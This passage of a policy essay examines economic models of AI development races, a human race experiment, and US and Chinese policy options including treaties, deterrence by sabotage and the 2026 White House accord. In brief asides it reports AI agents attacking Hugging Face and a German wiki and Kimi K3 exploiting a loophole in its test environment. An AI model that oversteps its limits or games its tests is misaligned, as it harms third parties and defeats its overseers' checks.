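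The paper also states that "the threat is greater for the creator", but it takes this assumption from earlier work, so its model is not evidence for the claim. The model does suggest that a risk restrains developers somewhat better if careful rivals can escape it.

### When holding back does not reduce the danger

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), the finance scholar David Tan models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The first state to deploy takes the whole prize if its system is safe, but both states suffer equally if it is not.

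Suppose that deployment costs $1 trillion, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each state $50 trillion. The expected cost of disaster to each state is then $5 trillion.

- The state that deploys first expects 90% of the prize, minus $5 trillion for the risk of disaster and $1 trillion for deployment.
- The state that waits expects to lose $5 trillion, because its rival's disaster would hit it just as hard.

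A state that is sure its rival will deploy compares these two outcomes. Both include the $5 trillion, so it cancels out, and the state will try to deploy first if the prize is worth more than $1.1 trillion. But deployment is profitable for that state only if the prize is worth more than $6.7 trillion. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region", where each state rushes to deploy a system that it expects to leave it worse off. If a planner counted the losses of both states, deployment would be worthwhile only if the prize exceeded $12.2 trillion.

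Making the disaster worse does not slow this race. If the cost to each state doubles to $100 trillion, a state still deploys for a prize of $1.1 trillion, but the prize needed to make deployment profitable rises to $12.2 trillion, so the suicide region doubles in width.

The problem gets worse when a state believes its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%. Letting the rival go first then appears to double the expected cost of disaster, from $5 trillion to $10 trillion. Going first seems to save $5 trillion at a cost of $1 trillion, so the state would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing.

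A private penalty does not cancel out, because only the state that deploys has to pay it. In the example, a $5 trillion penalty for an unsafe system raises the prize needed for a rush from $1.1 trillion to $1.7 trillion. Raising it to the planner's $12.2 trillion would take a penalty of $100 trillion, twice what the disaster costs each state. Tan concedes that this is more than any company or government could put up, and presents smaller penalties as a partial deterrent.

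Nobody could collect a penalty after the worst disasters, so Tan suggests taking a deposit in advance. A state would forfeit the deposit if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. The paper's equations do not quite match this proposal, because in them the state pays only if its system turns out to be unsafe. If a state were certain to lose its deposit for deploying without a certificate, a $10 trillion deposit would have the same effect as the $100 trillion penalty. That is still an enormous sum, but it may be closer to what a state could pay than the paper suggests.

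The other remedy is to leave the loser better off. In the example, guaranteeing the slower state about 45% of the prize would remove the reason to rush. States might agree to this more easily than to a penalty of trillions of dollars, but the slower state would have to trust the winner to share.

Tan's result depends on each state being sure that the other will deploy. If both held back, neither would suffer a disaster, and throughout the suicide region both would prefer that outcome. The paper contrasts its model with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides choose before the race starts. In that model, cooperation can last if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first.

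### When rivals can see and respond to restraint

The heads of two leading AI developers have indicated that they would slow down if their competitors did. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind. Asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused, he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also preferred this but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

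*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether firms could slow AI development without an enforceable agreement. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI and can pause or restart at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than AI does at full speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Those lost profits are the only harm in the model.

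The outcome depends on how the risk compares with the profit from racing. Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 10% and lowers its rival's by 5%. Suppose also that safety research advances half as fast as AI does at full speed, and that the risk is constant once AI is ahead of safety research.

| Risk of disaster per year | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Both firms race |
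| 2.5% to 5% | Both firms race, or both keep pace with safety research |
| Above 5% | Both firms keep pace with safety research |

When both firms race, each gains 10% from its own progress and loses 5% to its rival's, so a year at full speed adds 5% to profits. Slowing to the pace of safety research would add half as much, so racing is worth an extra 2.5% a year. If the risk is below 2.5%, both firms prefer racing even when they could agree to slow down. If it is between 2.5% and 5%, both would be better off slowing down, but each does so only if it expects the other to do the same. If it is above 5%, a firm with a small lead gains by slowing for a while, even against a rival that never slows.

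A high enough risk can therefore stop this race, unlike the one in Tan's model. The leading firm's restraint reduces the danger because the risk depends on the most advanced AI in existence. The rival also has a reason to slow down, because it wants to protect its future profits.

But firms may still accept far more risk than the public would. When the risk of disaster is 2% a year, both firms in the illustration race indefinitely, and the chance of disaster within ten years is about 18%. They accept this risk because they consider only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would slow down more readily if they also considered some of society's losses.

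Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress until it deploys a model can build a lead before its rival finds out. Between the two risk levels, the firms can then keep to a safe pace only if the delay before deployment is short. Above the higher level, a safe pace remains possible with any delay, but racing also becomes a stable outcome. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators such as METR track their unreleased models.

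*Racing to Ruin*, the economists' earlier paper, examines firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, they stop at a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster is certain. The same can happen if each firm thinks the other is too likely never to stop. Better monitoring does not always help, because a firm that expects to learn quickly of its rival's decision may wait for the rival to stop first.

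### How much of the speed comes from the prize

Developers race partly because they ignore one another's losses and partly because they want to win. Gan (2026) separates these two forces in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three developers compete during a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe caused by any one of them destroys what all three have at stake, but each counts only its own loss. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize.

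| Arrangement | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| A common limit on all three | 69 months | 6% |
| A common limit that may add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 28 months | 53% |
| Four developers race | 15 months | 81% |

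The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set how strongly the prize attracts developers so that the model would reproduce them. The model's output, 69 months, shows how much slower these developers would go if they chose one pace to maximise their combined interests, which leave out everyone else's losses. It does not measure how much faster real developers are going than they should.

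The model does not support a single figure for how much of the danger comes from competition, because the effects of the prize and of the losses developers ignore multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger it creates will take three times as much risk for the same prize. Removing the prize's link to speed first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that a common limit achieves. If developers first start counting all the danger they create, the prize accounts for only 39% of the reduction. The average of the two orders is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the race begins with a 25% chance of catastrophe.

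One developer slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common limit does. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common limit, the other two slow only partly, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Requiring more safety work also helps less than it might, because developers respond by racing faster. If all three raise the share of their computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls only to 54%. Gan therefore expects a voluntary September 2026 White House accord on safety checks to have little effect on developers' speed.

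If all three developers immediately publish every finding about AI capabilities, they slow to the pace of the common limit. None of them can get ahead, so they stop racing for the prize. Any extra research by one developer also speeds up all three and increases the danger in the same proportion, so each developer faces the same choice as the group.

This is not a prediction about today's open-weight models, because their developers publish only after training and usually keep some methods private. Gan notes that delays and private research would bring back part of the race. The economic model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too.

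### Why the models disagree

| Model | What a disaster costs a careful player | What happens if one player slows down | Effect of a worse shared disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Everything | Rivals cannot respond | Teams are more careful, because a rival's victory seems less bad by comparison |
| Han and colleagues | Nothing, half or all of its earnings | Some players copy their opponent | Little change, or slightly more recklessness |
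| Tan | As much as it costs the reckless player | The rival deploys anyway | No effect on when states deploy |
| Fudenberg and Koh | All future profits | The rival may slow down too | Racing stops if the risk is high enough |
| Gan | All it has at stake | Rivals slow down partly or not at all | Developers slow down, but less than they would together |

Most of the disagreement is about whether holding back prevents the disaster. A small change to the basic condition makes this clear. Let *q* be the probability that a rival will go ahead if the developer does not, and assume that the rival's system would be just as dangerous. The developer then avoids only part of the risk by holding back, so it goes ahead when

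*B* > (1 − *q*) · *p* · *s* · *H*

The government in the earlier example, which would bear 25% of the harm, stands to gain $100 billion and has an expected loss of $250 billion. It holds back if it thinks its rival is less than 60% likely to go ahead, and takes the risk itself if it thinks the probability is higher. When *q* is 100%, as Tan's result assumes, the right-hand side is zero and no disaster is large enough to deter it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival that can see the other firm slow down may do the same, so *q* can be low.

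A creator could therefore know that it would suffer first and most, and still go ahead because it expected someone else to build the system anyway. Believing that rivals are reckless can make each side act recklessly itself. Evidence that a rival would slow down could be more useful than another warning about how bad the disaster would be.

The models also define "shared" harm narrowly, as harm shared among the competitors, and leave out everyone else. In the basic example, other people bear 95% of the harm. A country with no AI industry is not a competitor in any of these races, although it might suffer badly. Including its losses would widen the gap between what the competitors choose and what would be best for everyone.

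### How people play the game

Real people may not calculate like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), about 340 people played a simple race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

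Under the remaining rules, described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), the player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two players split the points if they were level. The winner then risked losing everything, including earlier income. This risk increased with how often the winner had chosen the unsafe option, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk and kept any earlier income.

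In an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose the safe option could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose the unsafe option could expect 61 each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Across all the groups, people still chose the unsafe option 56% of the time in the first five rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups, and people's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict how they played.

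The opponent's behaviour mattered more. An unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafely in the next round, and players who had fallen behind tended to take more risks than those who were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the evidence is weaker than a planned test would provide. But the patterns fit the models in which players slow down only if they expect their rival to do the same.

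Language models are not a reliable substitute for human players. Pham and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models, and the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A smaller model, tested separately, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

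The human experiment tested only private risk, because a player's unsafe choices could never destroy the opponent's points. It gives some reason to doubt that a threat to the creators alone would make them careful, since many people made unsafe choices even when winning that way would probably destroy all their own points. But losing points in a game is very different from losing a company or a country, and the experiment did not test how people would play if a disaster also ruined their opponent or someone outside the race.

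## What governments and analysts conclude from the two claims

In the race game, people took more risks when their opponents did. Governments also have to guess how a rival will behave. Analysts who agree that weights cross borders and that a runaway system would endanger its makers still recommend opposite policies, partly because they make different guesses about rivals. Public statements don't reliably show what a government expects. A president who says the country is far ahead may believe it, or may want to reassure voters or discourage a rival.

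### Who has made the two claims

Writers who say that weights cross borders usually mean published weights. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of its 2024 report, warns that American developers cannot tell when or how "countries of concern" use downloaded weights for military research, because the model runs on the user's own machines. In September 2026 Khawam likewise said that developers lose control once they publish. The economist Kenneth Rogoff applied the idea to accidents, writing after the attack on Hugging Face that winning the AI race would matter little if it created "hazards that no country can contain".

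Direct statements that a runaway system harms its creators first seem to be rarer. Han and colleagues (2019) wrote that the threat is greater for the creator, but only as an assumption in their model. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns for limits on AI, told Euronews (2024) that the race to build AGI was "a suicide race", and that nobody would care about nationality if humanity died out. This implies that the creators would suffer too, but not that they would suffer first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) likewise argues that a state that loses control of its AI endangers every state.

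The online essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes the view of Anthropic's Dario Amodei that the Chinese people are "most likely to suffer" from their own government's use of AI for repression. This sounds similar to the claim about who is harmed by a runaway system, but an AI used for repression would be doing what its operator wanted.

These writers make one claim or the other, for different purposes, so it would be wrong to credit the pair to any of them. Four policies follow from versions of the claims, each with its own assumptions:

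| Policy | Whom a disaster would harm | What a rival would do |
|---|---|---|
| Every government regulates AI at home | At least the country that built the system | Regulate too, for its own sake |
| Rivals agree on limits | Many countries, whoever built the system | Keep an agreement that others can check |
| The more careful country stays ahead | Everyone, if a reckless country gets there first | Race whatever anyone else does |
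| States threaten to sabotage dangerous projects | Every state | Hold back if it expects to lose its project |

### Caution out of self-interest

Countries regulate drugs and aircraft to protect their own people, and Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, expects them to regulate AI for the same reason. Each government would allow AI tools that meet national safety standards and block AGI until its developer could show, with numbers, that people could control it. Tegmark's examples include the requirement that a nuclear reactor's risk of meltdown be below 0.0001% a year. Once the United States and China had each set their own rules, they would have a reason to align them and to press other countries to follow.

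A government has a selfish reason for this if it expects large losses at home. It clearly would in a disaster that could kill everyone, but this is less clear for smaller accidents. Most of the known harm in the incidents of 2026 fell on people outside the companies that built the models, and a government that cared only about its own citizens would have gained little by protecting a German wiki.

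The comparison with drugs is also incomplete, because a national ban largely protects people from a dangerous drug but leaves them exposed to dangerous AI built abroad. Tegmark's plan deals with this by having the United States and China coordinate and put pressure on other countries. The plan therefore depends on an international agreement, whether or not it is called a treaty.

Self-interest can also encourage risk-taking. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials who fear losing to a rival as much as they fear a disaster may tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control. Even a 10% chance would be 100,000 times the yearly limit Tegmark quotes for reactors.

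Governments sometimes restrain their own companies without a treaty, as the United States did with its June order to Anthropic. Officials defended that order as protection against people misusing a model for cyberattacks. The order shows that a government will act alone against a danger it recognises, but it is weak evidence of whether that government recognises the danger of an AI system running out of control.

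### An agreement between rivals

If a country's own rules cannot protect it from AI systems built elsewhere, it needs other countries to be careful too. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, published by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, argues that a shared sense of threat may be enough to get the two rivals to negotiate. Its precedents include agreements on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation, and a recent UN convention on cybercrime.

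The ozone precedent is only partly encouraging. Countries gave up little by banning the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, because manufacturers could replace them. Tegmark would answer that AI tools people can control are the replacement for AGI, but that is unlikely to persuade governments that want AGI for military reasons.

*US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a treaty that would limit AI development only when a serious threat, such as loss of control, came too close. Neither government would have to regulate alone and risk giving the other an advantage, and the two could sign without agreeing on whether AGI is two years away or ten. They would still have to agree on when the threat was too close, and the companies facing restrictions would hold most of the evidence.

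Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that either side would keep such an agreement to pause. Armed forces want AI that can hack and act on its own, and these abilities are the most likely to trigger a pause. Without a way to check, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would carry on. This is a strong objection to a pause based on trust, but it does not rule out every agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that AI systems could inspect a rival's data centre and report only whether the rival was breaking the rules, without revealing its secrets.

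*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) argues that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI. One of its alternatives is an "AI cartel" that would separate military uses from civilian ones.

An agreement would also have to deal with published weights. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate from the UK's AISI that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. If a treaty paused only closed models, anyone might be able to download a model with similar abilities within months. The two governments could also cover future open-weight releases, but they could not recall copies people already have. Hedlin concludes that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority. That might change which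 models people download, though anyone who downloads one could still remove many of its safeguards.

### Staying ahead of a reckless rival

Someone who expects a rival to race regardless will see an agreement as a trap. *The Hopium Wars* quotes Amodei's proposal that a coalition of democracies develop AI quickly, deny its adversaries chips and gain military superiority. The coalition would then share the benefits with countries that supported it, until its rivals decided they were better off joining. Tegmark replies that China would almost certainly race too, and that both sides would then cut corners on safety.

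The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how similar thinking shaped American policy, which supported the country's AI companies and used export controls to slow China down.

Amodei's position has since become more cautious. In January 2026, he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, though he still warned that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. Leavy (2026) rejects even this compromise in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

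The country in front can slow down without falling behind, but only for as long as its lead lasts. If China is three to seven months behind, the United States can spend that long on extra safety work before China catches up. A country that uses its lead to go faster gives up that time, and its own systems will probably be the first capable enough to run out of control.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. A slightly better model does not obviously give a country military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy, allies and much else. Bauschard also questions whether the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh those factors.

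The essay on nationalism questions why Americans should fear the Chinese government in particular. It argues that a government that represses its own people is not necessarily a threat to others, so the test should be whether it is aggressive abroad. The distinction is fair but incomplete, because a government with peaceful intentions could still build a system that ran out of control, and its intentions could change once it had a large military advantage.

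The case for guarding weights depends less on one's view of China than any other part of this policy does. Guarding weights also keeps them from criminals, so a country that preferred an agreement would still have that reason to do it. But it would not preserve much of a lead by itself, because rivals can catch up without stealing anything.

### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (former head of Google) and Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI), rejects both a voluntary pause and a race for dominance. It argues that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. The state might lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate every other state, so its rivals would have a reason to stop the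 project either way.

The authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

- spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings
- stealing weights, secretly degrading training or making chips fail more often
- openly launching cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants
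- physically attacking those sites
- threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI

A state would not bid for AI dominance if it expected rivals to sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists and needs no lengthy treaty negotiations, but they want governments to make it more stable. They say each side should know what the other would do at each stage, and large data centres should be far from cities in case of attack. They also want inspections to help rivals distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers.

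This plan is attractive because it does not depend on whom a runaway system would harm. Sabotage hurts the state that took the risk, as the private penalty does in Tan's model, so it can deter a state that the prospect of a shared disaster would not. It could also deter a government that felt sure its own system was safe.

But a threat of sabotage works only if rivals can recognise a dangerous project in time. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took weeks to understand what its own agents were doing, and a foreign spy would usually know less than the developer. A training run that has become too risky is also harder to identify than a nuclear missile. A government that guessed wrong could attack a harmless project and start the wider conflict that the threat was supposed to prevent.

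The plan also conflicts with strict security for weights. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to keep weights away from terrorists and other "rogue actors", yet deterrence requires that foreign intelligence agencies can still reach the project. Defences would have to stop criminals but not capable states, which is roughly the level of security the leading developers had in 2026. The conflict is partial, since a state might be able to disable a data centre's cooling without being able to copy the weights. But reaching RAND's highest security level would make a developer harder to sabotage, as well as making its weights harder to steal.

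In autumn 2026, the American president promised to stay far ahead, and China agreed to talks. This public behaviour does not look much like the standoff the theory describes, but it is only weak evidence against the theory, because governments would keep sabotage and many threats of it secret.

### The Washington summit

In mid-September 2026, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for AI development to slow down. Two days later, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

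President Xi Jinping arrived in Washington the following week for a three-day visit. According to the White House account reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two leaders set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the summit as having produced few breakthroughs and notes that Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's statements.

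The agreement is modest, but it suggests that both governments think an AI incident in one country could matter to the other. If a runaway system harmed only its creators, neither would have much need for an incident channel. But agreeing to one requires little of either government. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, points out that China declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon dispute, and that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. Thorbecke would prefer more direct contact between companies and researchers.

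Trump soon made clear that the channel would not lead to joint work. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his explanation on September 26: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He also compared fears about AI with other supposed hoaxes and ruled out putting on "brakes". Three days later, he said that governing AI with Xi would harm American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

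The two positions are compatible because a government can want to hear about a rival's accident without sharing its technology or accepting joint rules. But Trump reasons as if safety cooperation meant handing over an advantage, which is true of only some kinds of cooperation. Telling China how to stop an agent attacking Chinese hospitals would not require giving China the model.

In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thinks that neither significant safety legislation nor global cooperation is likely before a major incident. If so, who is harmed could influence how governments respond, because a disaster at home would put more pressure on them than one abroad.

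### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that companies with leading models should have:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
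- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of an early warning before the attack on Hugging Face, and a board committee might have asked questions sooner. But a board is mainly responsible to its company, so it has less reason to care about losses to people outside it.

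The accord creates no new legal requirements but leaves open the possibility that laws will eventually make sense. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

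The accord most closely resembles the idea that governments will be cautious out of self-interest, except that it applies to companies. Each company is expected to look after its own models, and the accord does not cover any developer in China. Companies already worried about damage to their own systems and reputations may follow it without enforcement. A company that thought it could gain by ignoring the accord would risk bad publicity but would not be fined.

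### What Beijing and Chinese companies say

Thorbecke writes that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. That suspicion is understandable, since Amodei has supported both slower development and restrictions on chips for China, but it does not show that the warnings are wrong.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released in September, contains similar warnings. It describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether this could exceed human control. The government also published an English version, which Thorbecke thinks was clearly aimed at Western readers. The document may be partly diplomacy, but Xi made a similar point to Trump about keeping AI under human control. Xi also has an obvious interest in preventing disorder at home, whatever other countries do.

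Some people in China's AI industry think they have not yet encountered the dangers Americans describe. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose them. He suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks", though he accepted the need for balance. Huawei sells AI chips, so it would profit from faster development.

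Xu's remark assumes that the risk to a country comes mainly from its own models, which is close to the claim that a runaway system harms its creators first. If that is right, a country in second place has little selfish reason to slow down until it has almost caught up. But an American agent could harm a company in Shanghai just as easily as one harmed a wiki in Germany.

Chinese developers also have their own evidence of the risks. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his co-authors warn in a paper that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Frontier Security, an American firm, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its closed test environment during a hacking test. If Chinese models are only months behind, their developers may soon face the risks themselves.

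### What researchers and the public think

Opinion surveys are of limited help because they usually cover how likely a disaster is, not whom it would harm. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the question wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

The American public seems more willing to accept slower progress than its president was in September 2026. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible. The survey does not show how many of the 80% would change their minds if slowing down meant China took the lead.
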